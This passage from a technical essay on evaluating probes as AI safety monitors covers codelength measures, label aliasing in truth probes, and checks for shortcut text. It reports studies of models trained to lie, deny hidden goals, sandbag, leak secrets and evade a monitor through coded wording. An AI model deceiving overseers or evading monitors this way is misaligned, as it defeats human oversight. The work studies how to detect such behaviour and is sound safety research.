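5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the last block.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, the total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to S − 1.

Bob can decode each block because he can train the same probe on the labels he already has. Each probe predicts only labels it did not see in training, so memorising helps only when it carries over to new examples. The team has to fix its training settings in advance, since Bob cannot tune them on labels he has not yet received.

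The table works through the procedure for the refund transcripts with invented losses, once for layer 20 and once for layer 12.

| Labels already sent | Next block | Loss per label, layer 20 | Bits, layer 20 | Loss per label, layer 12 | Bits, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.68 | 68 | 0.97 | 97 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.57 | 114 | 0.91 | 182 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.49 | 196 | 0.78 | 312 |
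| 800 | 800 | 0.43 | 344 | 0.58 | 464 |
| Total | 1,600 | | 822 | | 1,155 |

Suppose both probes reach a test loss of 0.40 when trained on all 1,600 transcripts. The code for layer 12 is still 333 bits longer because its probe learned more slowly.

Researchers often report compression, the uniform codelength divided by the actual codelength. Compression is 1.9 for layer 20 and 1.4 for layer 12. This ratio is misleading when one label is rare. In live traffic with one false reply per thousand conversations, a code that uses only this proportion, and no activations, reaches a compression of 88. A safety team should therefore compare its codelength with n × H(Y), the length of the code that uses only the label proportions.

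### The price of the probe in the online code

The online code contains no separate term for the probe. Voita and Titov estimate the probe's code length by taking the total online code length and subtracting the data code length of a probe trained on all the examples. The estimate depends on whether one measures that final probe's loss on the training data or on new data.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses new data. For the refund transcripts, this gives an excess of 822 − 640 = 182 bits at layer 20 and 515 bits at layer 12. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a similar quantity as the area between a learning curve and the level at which it flattens out. A probe that learns quickly has a small area and is simple in this sense.

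The usual argument for the online code has a gap. Bob, who receives the message, ends up with the trained weights, so the message must contain information about them, but every bit of it encodes a label. To address this, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the loss on the training data from the length of the online code and call the difference the regret. They prove that the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights when the model fits its training labels almost perfectly.

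The two versions differ most when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the refund team replaces its 1,600 labels with coin tosses. No probe can predict the next block, so the online code takes at least 1,600 bits on average. A logistic regression with several thousand weights can still memorise the tosses, so its training loss is close to zero and the regret is about 1,600 bits. Its loss on new transcripts is at least 1 bit per label, so the excess is about zero. The excess is therefore the better measure of how much a probe learned about future conversations.

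### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which each word has a random but consistent tag. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and read activations from ELMo. Layer 0 holds ELMo's vectors for single words, before the model uses the rest of the sentence. Each table cell gives the result for real tags, then for random tags.

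| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Judging from the compression figures reported with these results, a kbit is 1,024 bits. The training set has 950,028 labels, so the online code at layer 1 uses about 0.10 bits per label for real tags and 0.56 for random ones, compared with 5.49 for a uniform code over 45 tags. Random tags need more than five times as many bits as real ones at this layer, but accuracy differs by only 5.6 percentage points.

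At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. The activations there identify the word, which is enough to determine its random tag but not always its real one. Even so, the probe had to learn each word's random tag separately, and the online code was 302 kbits long for the random tags, compared with 173 kbits for the real ones.

With the variational code, the same difference appears in the size of the probe. At layer 1, the pruned probe kept 55 and 35 units in its last two layers when trained on real tags, and 272 and 260 when trained on random ones. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for a suitably small probe, whereas here minimising the codelength also produced a small probe.

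Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units each. At layer 0, all but the two narrowest probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. The code was shorter for real tags with all ten probes. Codelength did depend on the probe, but much more for random tags, where the online codelength ranged from 275 to 438 kbits, than for real tags, where it ranged from 163 to 173 kbits.

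Voita and Titov call accuracy "wrong" in those eight settings, which is fair only if the aim is to measure effort. A probe can extract the random tags from layer 0 more reliably than the real ones, and a certificate of extraction should include that result.

Codelength also ranks ELMo layers 1 and 2 consistently for tagging. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 with one random seed and at layer 2 with another. The online code for real tags was shorter at layer 1 in all ten settings, ranging from 87 to 96 kbits, compared with 107 to 116 kbits at layer 2. This ranking agrees with conditional probing but not with selectivity, which was higher at layer 2.

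To compare ELMo with an untrained model, Voita and Titov kept its word vectors and randomised the layers above them. On a larger tagging dataset, the probe's accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the random one. The online codes were 192 and 294 kbits, a difference of 53%. The code for the word vectors alone was 462 kbits, so the random layers still achieved more than 60% of the saving that the trained layers did.

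The variational code is not always shorter for the trained model. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was 56.8 kbits with the trained model and 54.3 with the random one. The online code was shorter with the trained model, at 55 kbits compared with 65. Voita and Titov conclude that the two methods agree, which is true of nearly all their results, and they leave the choice between them to the user. The variational code shows the size of the pruned probe, while the online code is easier to implement because it needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training.

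### Codelength and V-information

The online code uses probes from a family V and measures each probe's loss on examples it has not seen. As with a single finished probe, subtracting this loss per label from H_V(Y) gives an estimate of V-information that, on average, is never too high. At layer 20, the code takes 822 / 1,600 = 0.51 bits per label, which gives an estimate of 0.49 bits of V-information. The final probe's test loss gave a higher estimate, 0.60 bits, because the online code also counts the poor predictions of the early probes.

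This cost of learning becomes negligible per label as the data grow. Suppose that the loss at layer 20 after training on i transcripts is

L(i) = 0.36 + 64 / (100 + i),

which roughly reproduces the losses in the table. If the team retrains the probe after every transcript, the total cost of learning more than triples between 1,600 transcripts and a million. Per label, it falls from 0.11 bits to 0.0006. The codelength per label therefore approaches 0.36 bits, which is the conditional V-entropy if training eventually finds the best probe in the family. Donoway and colleagues give the general condition, which is that the total cost of learning must grow more slowly than the number of examples.

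Codelength mostly reflects how fast a probe learns when the dataset is small, and how well the best probe predicts when the dataset is very large. A probe may learn quickly from a layer but predict poorly even with plenty of data, or learn slowly but eventually predict well.

### When the amount of data decides the ranking

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object to codelength for this reason. In their example, each input is a string of d bits, and the label indicates whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. They compare two representations of the input, the raw string and a copy of the label with a fixed rate of random errors. A learner can use the noisy label at once but can never correct its errors. It learns almost nothing from the raw strings at first, but once it has about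 d examples, it can find the hidden subset by solving a system of linear equations.

Let d be 1,000 and let the noisy label be wrong 10% of the time. A learner that knows this error rate needs 0.47 bits per label with the noisy representation. With the raw strings, it needs about 1 bit for each of the first 1,000 labels and almost nothing afterwards.

| Examples | Code with noisy label (bits) | Code with raw string (bits) |
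|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 4,690 | about 1,000 |

Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal in ELMo, using Voita and Titov's tagging task and probe. The online code was 12% shorter at layer 0 than at layer 1 with 461 labelled words, but 76% longer with 474,838.

The same argument applies to the random tags at layer 0. With a fixed vocabulary and a probe large enough to memorise it, the loss on random tags would fall towards zero as the training text grew, but the loss on real tags would not, because layer 0 contains nothing about the sentence. With enough text, the code for random tags would become shorter than the code for real tags. Codelength's success in all ten settings therefore depends on the size of the training set, which was 950,028 words.

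Whitney and colleagues propose that the team first choose a loss ε that would count as solving the task. Let L(i) be the expected loss on new examples after training on i examples. They define

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε.

Surplus description length is the number of extra bits used before the probe's loss reaches a target ε, and ε sample complexity is the number of labels needed to reach it. For the layer 20 curve and ε = 0.44, the loss reaches the target after 700 transcripts, with a surplus of about 77 bits. More data does not change either figure. A team with only 500 transcripts would learn that it needs more, whereas codelength would have ranked the layers anyway.

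For ELMo, Whitney and colleagues set the target at a loss of 0.1. Layer 1 reached it with 237,967 labelled words. Layer 2 needed 474,838, the largest size they reported, and layer 0 did not reach it. These are the smallest training sizes tested that met the target, so the true minimums could be lower.

They also define a surplus relative to the lowest possible loss, and describe it as bounded. It is bounded only if the probe's loss approaches that limit quickly enough. With the layer 20 curve, the surplus over 0.36 grows without bound, though very slowly, so a team should choose an ε above the best loss it expects.

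The ranking can still depend on ε. With a target loss of 0.5 bits, the noisy label in the example solves the task immediately, while the raw string needs about 1,000 examples. With a target of 0.1 bits, only the raw string can succeed. Whitney and colleagues accept this and treat ε as part of a system's design specification. That suits a monitor because a company can derive a target loss from the errors it will tolerate, whereas the size of its dataset is often arbitrary.

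### What effort means for a monitor

Confirmed cases of misconduct are scarce, so the number of examples a probe needs can determine whether a company can build a monitor. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured this number for 20 language models and six safety tasks, with up to a million labels per task. They report probe error (1 − AUROC) rather than codelength, but their curves also show how much labeled data a probe needs.

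On the task of separating true from false statements, they fitted

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N),

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and E(N) is the error that remains with unlimited labels. B is a constant, which was 3,400 for the Qwen2.5 models. The smallest of these models, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to bring its probe halfway from guessing to the lowest achievable error. The largest, with 72 billion, needed 240. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.53 with 100 labels and 0.86 with 10,000. The fit is only approximate, with a typical deviation of 0.03 and a largest one of 0.115.

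The best probe also depended on the number of labels, as Whitney and colleagues' argument would suggest. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a logistic regression on the last token was better with fewer than 9,100 labels, and a larger probe that reads every layer and token was better with more. A team with 500 confirmed cases would therefore be mistaken to copy the probe that won in a study with a million.

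Once a probe works, the effort that went into training it no longer matters. In the refund example, layers 12 and 20 both end with a loss of 0.40, and the longer code for layer 12 is no reason to expect more missed falsehoods. A company that has already collected all the labels it will ever have should choose between layers by their loss on held-out transcripts. Whitney and colleagues concede the same for any fixed dataset. The effort matters again whenever the company must train a new probe, and Wu and Wei point out that each new model needs one. If the old labels no longer apply to the new model's replies, the company would have reason to prefer the layer whose probe learns from fewer examples.

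A short code also suggests that the label corresponds to a regular pattern in the activations. Voita and Titov interpret codelength as the strength of this regularity, which final accuracy can hide. A short code is some evidence that the probe did not have to memorise cases one by one. But the regularity may have nothing to do with deception. For example, a probe that recognises only a change in the company's standard greeting might need just a few dozen transcripts, and its code would be very short. Such shortcuts may even get shorter codes than the intended property, because they are often easier to learn.

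Codelength also does not show that the model uses the information. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) used the online code to measure how easily a probe could read a person's gender from BERT-type models' activations for short biographies. Some debiasing methods made the models' outputs less biased but made gender easier to read from the activations. In layers near the end of the networks, the gender labels also compressed better with activations from randomly initialised copies than with those from the trained models, so a team that measures codelength still needs a random-weight baseline.

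An online code no shorter than n × H(Y) shows only that this learner found nothing useful with this many labels. For the raw strings in Whitney and colleagues' example, that would be the result for almost all of the first 1,000 examples, just before the learner became perfect.

### Codelength in recent research

Researchers still use the online code, though mostly outside safety. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to measure how well models of word formation represent the features of speech sounds. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines it with a control task to probe a model that forecasts time series. A good probe should shorten the code for the real labels but not for the control labels.

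Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used the online code with five language models, including Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They tested explanations that assign an importance score to each word of the input. A classifier had to predict from the five highest scores whether the model had answered from the supplied text or from memory. They reported bits per example alongside mutual information because their estimate of mutual information was prone to overfitting. However, the classifier took importance scores as input, not activations.

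In the closest use in safety research, Donoway and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, ask whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new capability or brings out one it already had. The difference matters because someone with few resources could bring out a dangerous capability the model already has. Their excess description length measures how much the model learns from its fine-tuning labels that helps it predict new examples. They expect this measure to grow differently with the amount of data in the two cases.

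Codelength appears to be rare in studies of probes that detect deception, harm or misuse, which usually report AUROC. Learning curves are uncommon too. Of the five earlier safety-probe studies that Wu and Wei compared, only *Constitutional Classifiers++* had varied the number of labelled examples. The other four don't show how many a probe would need to work equally well on a new model.

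## Checking what the label stands for

The refund team's label marks whether a reply contradicts the customer's record, yet the team calls its classifier a deception probe. V-information, codelength and selectivity depend only on the activations and the labels, so renaming the probe would not change their values. If "the reply contradicts the record" and "the assistant meant to mislead the customer" are either both true or both false for every transcript, a probe gets the same score for both.

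Controls help only when the data include cases where the intended property and its rival don't coincide. The team could rule out the product as an explanation because the transcripts included both false and honest replies about each product. If every false reply had been about one product and every honest reply about another, no analysis of those transcripts could have distinguished the two explanations.

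### True answers and prescribed answers

*The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this complete overlap "perfect aliasing." The paper found that some truth probes score below chance when a model deceives. In the paper's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns new letters to the bit's two values, so the output letter alone does not reveal the bit.

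| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The two columns agree for allies, so a probe trained only on allies has the same weights whichever label its trainer has in mind. For rivals, the columns are opposites. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with true bit 1, and s₀ its score on one with true bit 0. Then

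AUROC (true bit) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

AUROC (prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀),

because the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. The probabilities cover every possible outcome, so the two AUROCs add up to one.

The paper trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning to play this game until the model gave a false answer on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

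This changes how to read reports that a model has lost or hidden the truth. A probe with no information about the true bit would score about 0.5. A score of 0.006 means that the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, which requires information about the bit. The paper's second probe, trained on data that also included labelled rival trials, scored 1.000 on the same test activations. Its training set was about twice as large, which may explain part of the improvement, but the result still shows that a linear probe could recover the bit.

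The paper cites two earlier reports of truth or deception probes scoring below chance, with AUROCs of 0.376 (an average over four models) and 0.374. If the true and prescribed answers were opposites in those studies, the same probes would score 0.624 and 0.626 for the prescribed answer. The paper does not claim that the answers were opposites, and the models' activations may really have changed.

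Aliasing does not always make a truth probe fail. Two other models in the study learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was, but their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. The training labels were consistent with both interpretations, and only the rival trials could show which one fitted a particular probe.

A related error can arise when a team retrains its probe for each condition it compares. The paper tested 14 rewordings of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, without changing the model's weights. Probes retrained on allies for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A probe trained once, on a reference wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same rivals. For one wording, the retrained and fixed probes were both perfect on held-out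 allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on rivals.

Partial aliasing is common in deception research, where many probes learn to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one. Their label is "the prompt asked for a lie", but a safety team wants to know whether the model lied. With equal numbers of both instructions, and counting only trials on which the deceptive instruction demands a lie, the two labels agree at the rate

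γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is the model's rate of lying under that instruction. In one of the paper's tests, Gemma-2-9B lied on 11.1% of trials under honest instructions and 86.7% under deceptive ones, so the labels agreed on ½ × (0.889 + 0.867) = 87.8% of trials. With a perfectly obedient model they would agree on all of them.

The paper tested whether such a probe detects the deceptive instruction or actual lying by using only trials with that instruction, so that only the lying varied. It held out one wording of the instructions at a time, and two of the five wordings produced enough cases of both obedience and disobedience for a test. At the final layer, the AUROC for actual lying was 0.607 on one and 0.080 on the other. The probes had learned to recognise the instruction, but their scores did not consistently indicate whether the model obeyed it.

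### Text that gives the label away

A probe can also detect text that happens to accompany the behaviour. The direct test is to remove that text and measure how far the AUROC falls. *The Truth Was Never Gone* includes such a test in its instruction experiment. Four of its five pairs of instructions used opposed words, such as "truth" and "falsehood". The fifth avoided this vocabulary and only spelled out which value to report. At layer 8, probes trained on one of the four pairs and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.948. The average fell to 0.497 on the fifth pair, so the probes had learned the vocabulary. The problem largely disappeared deeper in the network, where probes at layers 24 and 32, trained on any four of the five pairs, reached at least 0.974 on the one left out.

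The secret bit poses a similar problem, because the system prompt states it and a probe may simply find a copy. In a variant of the game, the model has to work out the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". A probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but a probe for the inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at layer 24, which counts against simple copying.

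The rule had to vary between prompts for this test to work. When every training prompt used "more than", the probe scored 1.000 as early as layer 8, because detecting which queue was longer was enough. The paper then tested the same probe with the rule reversed, and its AUROC at layers 16 and 20 fell to 0.000.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, left the text in place and measured how much the text could explain. An AI agent holds a secret, such as a software access token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first agent often refuses several times before giving in. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a linear probe reads its activations and predicts whether the output will contain the secret.

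Raghav scored only outputs produced after the agent had opened the file containing the secret, because otherwise the probe could do well by detecting whether the agent had opened it. The AUROC compares outputs only within the same scenario and round, so the probe can't raise its score by using the fact that leaks tend to come early. On new runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe reached 0.98. A classifier trained on word counts from the latest message, with the secret masked, reached 0.96, so the words of the request were enough to achieve almost all of the probe's success.

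As with a failed control, the probe may still be a useful monitor, but the team can no longer support the claim that it detects something the model has not expressed. To support that claim, they need cases where the text is not enough to determine the label and someone knows the right label by other means.

### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to evaluate such detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Labelling a transcript as strategically deceptive requires a judgement about the model's beliefs and goals, and the text may not contain enough evidence to make it.

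One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum deceives predators by instinct when it plays dead, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second model. Training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to hide the bias, or it may only have learned a habit of criticising certain applicants. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

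Role-play causes a different problem. One widely used honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts from this test, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had. An author who writes a lying character is not deceiving the reader, so it is unclear whether "deceptive" is the right label for this reply.

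Prompts can also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed its belief about its identity, in which case the false answer was honest. In the role-play test, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always worked.

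Such ambiguities make an AUROC hard to interpret. Suppose that half of the "deceptive" examples in a test set are strategic and half are reflexes. A probe that detects all the strategic cases but performs at chance on the reflexes scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. A probe that does the reverse also scores 0.75. The company needs the first probe but can't tell the two apart by their AUROC.

A model sometimes states an intention to deceive in its written reasoning, which is enough to label the transcript deceptive. But if a team labels only these transcripts as deceptive, it labels every unstated deception as honest. A probe that responds to words about deceiving would then look perfect. Smith and colleagues also consider a simpler target, statements that the model knows to be false. They regard it as promising but expect similar problems, since a team must still establish what the model believes.

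### Asking for the model's belief first

Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this simpler target. They credited a model with a belief if the context contained clear evidence, such as the output of a tool, or if the model reliably gave the answer in a neutral setting, before anyone added a reason to lie. They also did so if the model could hardly have succeeded in training without learning the fact. They trained their probes on 152,980 transcripts that could be labelled using only the context or common knowledge. About half of these transcripts contained a false statement. They estimated that 0.74% of the labels in the full dataset were wrong. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that the transcript alone cannot reveal.

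For one test, they asked each model multiple-choice questions ten times each and kept only those it answered the same way every time. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer and collected both responses that followed the hint and responses that did not. They discarded questions where a response mentioned the answer key, because that would have revealed the label. This left between 197 and 601 questions per model.

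The researchers used the probe to score replies to a follow-up question rather than the answer itself. They added a question such as "Would you have given the same answer without outside help?", inserted "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and took the difference between the two scores. This cancels whatever the rest of the conversation contributes equally to both. It also partly answers the objection that prompts change beliefs, because even if the hint persuaded the model that the new answer is correct, the claim that it would have given that answer anyway is still false. The model may not know that the claim is false, however.

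For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the most flexible of the four probe types scored close to the maximum, but so did a much simpler measure, the model's preference for "No" over "Yes" in reply to the same question. The probe had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

A second test used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China are known to answer falsely. All four types of probe scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers, and the researchers kept only those it rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes the test easier than ordinary use. A "deceptive" label also shows only that an answer is false, not that the model believed it to be false.

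The third test used eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The researchers compared denials of the real goal with denials of goals the model did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two others. The median was 0.908, against 0.913 for the model's own preference between admitting and denying. The test also kept only lies that a monitor had flagged in the model's reasoning, which raises a problem that Smith and colleagues identified. The researchers removed that reasoning before the probe read the activations, but the test still leaves out lies that the model's reasoning never mentioned.

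On the remaining model, which was trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when the conversation doesn't involve that goal. Because an explanation like this could excuse any miss, they tested it by adding an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation. The AUROC rose to 0.93.

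A model's beliefs may even differ between settings. The researchers trained a model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to behave normally with free users. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. An auditor who tested only the free service would therefore have found nothing. The researchers suggest that the model plays a different character for free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal.

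### Harmful requests and unsafe replies

A clear label can still be the wrong one for the certificate. In an example from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refuses. A probe trained to detect harmful requests gives a score of 0.998, while one trained to predict unsafe responses gives 0.069. Both are correct, but a company that used the first probe to count unsafe behaviour would record an incident every time its model refused a harmful request.

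The two targets are easy to confuse because most unsafe replies follow harmful requests. One of the Llama tests in the study had 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, and 49 unsafe replies. Suppose all 49 followed harmful requests, and a probe gives every harmful request the same high score and every harmless request a lower one. It then ranks the 49 above the 500 harmless cases and level with the 451 other harmful ones. Its AUROC for unsafe replies is (500 + ½ × 451) / 951 = 0.76, even though it detects only whether the request is harmful. Among harmful requests alone, its AUROC is 0.5 because they all get the same score.

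Li and colleagues propose a "validation contract" of eleven tests, which they call gates. Eight concern prediction, one measures resistance to attack, and two concern causal claims. They fixed the contract before their final runs, though they later amended parts of it. The table gives the main conditions and results for their original probes.

| Gate | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training pairs express the intended property, without placeholders or badly unbalanced categories | Partial: 4 of 22 checks failed |
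| Layer | The chosen layer lies in the middle or later part of the network, with results for nearby layers | Pass |
| Shortcut | Paraphrasing lowers AUROC by less than 15 points | Pass: 0.7 points |
| Transfer | AUROC of at least 0.75 on new categories of harm | Pass |
| Length control | Matching examples by length changes AUROC by at most 5 points, or the analysis adjusts for length | Partial |
| Natural distribution | AUROC of at least 0.70 on real conversations | Partial: 4 of 8 datasets tested |
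| Input only | The probe beats a classifier on the input embeddings by at least 10 points | Pass in most cases |
| Permutation | Training on shuffled labels gives an AUROC within 0.05 of 0.5 | Pass |
| Obfuscation | Report the fall in AUROC when an attacker alters the activations; no threshold | 50.6 points under the strongest attack |
| Triangulation | Three intervention methods agree on the size of effects | Fail on all four model families |
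| Specificity | Removing the probe's direction leaves other abilities intact | Pass on Llama, fail on Qwen3, others untested |

A probe can pass the shortcut gate and still rely on a shortcut. In the main scenario, Li and colleagues presented requests as numbered items in an evaluation, and the numbers turned out to correlate with the labels. Paraphrasing the requests left the numbers in place, so a probe that relied on the numbers would have passed. In some comparisons, the same requests also appeared in both the training and test sets.

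The researchers therefore ran a second study with new probes. They gave every item the same number and kept all copies of a request on the same side of each split. A logistic regression used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the response would be unsafe. The researchers labeled a response unsafe if at least three of four AI judges called it unsafe. The table shows the results.

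| Model | Unsafe responses (of 1,000) | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

The last column matters most because recognising harmful requests gives no advantage there. The new probes do predict behaviour, although the often-quoted 0.983 comes from the best of four models and is based on 49 unsafe responses. It is less certain what the probes detect. If a model refuses requests about violence but answers those about fraud, a probe could succeed by recognising the topic. Raghav's result is a reason to train a text classifier on the same labels before attributing a probe's accuracy to the activations.

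A label can also track response length instead of the property it is meant to record. In a scenario that changed the persona used in the conversation, the label recorded whether a follow-up request succeeded. On Llama, response length alone predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. Length also beat the probe on Qwen3 and Gemma. The probe was ahead only on Mistral, by 0.025. Because the label on Llama was almost equivalent to whether the response was long or short, even a perfect probe would have been hard to distinguish from a word count.

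In the sycophancy scenario, the judges disagreed. Li and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two large general-purpose models scored 0.80 with each other but only 0.24 and 0.28 with a specialised safety classifier. A probe trained on one judge's labels could therefore score poorly when tested against another's.

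### Comparing probes with judges that read the output

Whether a probe beats a text-based judge depends heavily on the judge. In their main scenario, Li and colleagues first compared their probes with a list of 16 text patterns that indicate refusal. The probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.385, largely because the patterns did worse than chance. Compared with the best single AI judge for each target, the probe scored 0.018 higher on harmful requests and 0.010 lower on unsafe responses. The researchers chose both the probe and the judge after seeing the results, so neither difference shows which is better. The small deficit on unsafe responses is still notable because only the judge could read the response.

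A scoring mistake can produce an even larger false lead. The researchers had reversed a judge's scores, so its AUROC on requests to Qwen3-8B was 0.150 and the probe appeared to lead by 0.818. After they corrected the mistake, the judge's AUROC was 0.938 and the probe's lead was 0.030.

The probe and the baseline it is compared with also need comparable training. Raghav had a commercial model estimate from the conversation whether the agent was about to leak the secret. The model had seen no labelled examples and scored 0.75, compared with the probe's 0.98. The word-count classifier, trained on the same labels as the probe, scored 0.96, so most of that gap came from training rather than from access to activations.

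The same question applies to the agent tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, because their text monitors also worked from a prompt without training on the dataset. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged a share of sabotage steps 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large language model. The probe had not trained on these agent tasks either, so it had no direct advantage of the kind in Raghav's study. But a comparison with a text monitor trained on the same transcripts would be fairer.

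Raghav's probe flagged disclosures that the operator had permitted, which suggests that it detected upcoming disclosures more than rule violations. For an operator who allows some disclosures, a judge that understood the rule might be a better monitor even if its AUROC on the test were lower.

### What a reviewer should ask for

For the refund assistant, or any other probe that someone offers as evidence, a reviewer can ask the company for the following:

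- A written rule for the label, with a list of other properties that would produce similar labels. The company should count the test examples on which each rival disagrees with the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a minimum of 25. If a rival agrees with the label on 95% of transcripts, the refund team's 400 test transcripts contain only about 20 disagreements, and it needs 25 / 0.05 = 500.
- The probe's score on the disagreements alone. For a probe of unsafe behaviour, this includes harmful requests that the model refused.
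- The fall in AUROC after deleting any text that might give the label away, and after deleting a random passage of the same length. The second figure shows how much damage any deletion does.
- The source of the labels and the rate at which independent labellers agree. If an AI judge supplied them, the company should not also use it as the comparison. Li and colleagues once gave a judge a perfect AUROC in this way.
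- For any claim about lying, evidence of what the model believed, obtained without the pressure to lie. The company should state in advance which result would count as a miss by the probe and which as a sign that the model did not hold the belief.
- Scores for response length, for the model's own answer to a direct question, and for a text classifier trained on the same labels. The reviewer should check any comparison that scores below 0.5 for reversed labels.
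- For comparisons between prompts or versions of a model, results from one fixed probe as well as from retrained ones. A fixed probe can fail too. One that *The Truth Was Never Gone* trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 on inferred bits, where retrained probes reached 1.000.

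## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe may read a property that plays no part in the model's behaviour, even if the probe's label has been well checked. A model uses a property if removing or changing it in the activations changes what the model does, so a team has to make such an intervention to support a claim of use.

The engineers could have the refund assistant answer 400 conversations twice, once normally and once without the component that the probe reads. Suppose the normal run contains 120 false replies and the edited run contains 50. If removing an unrelated component of similar size leaves 118, the component that the probe reads affects how often the assistant gives false replies. If the edited run instead contains 117, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit may have missed part of what the model uses.

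### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

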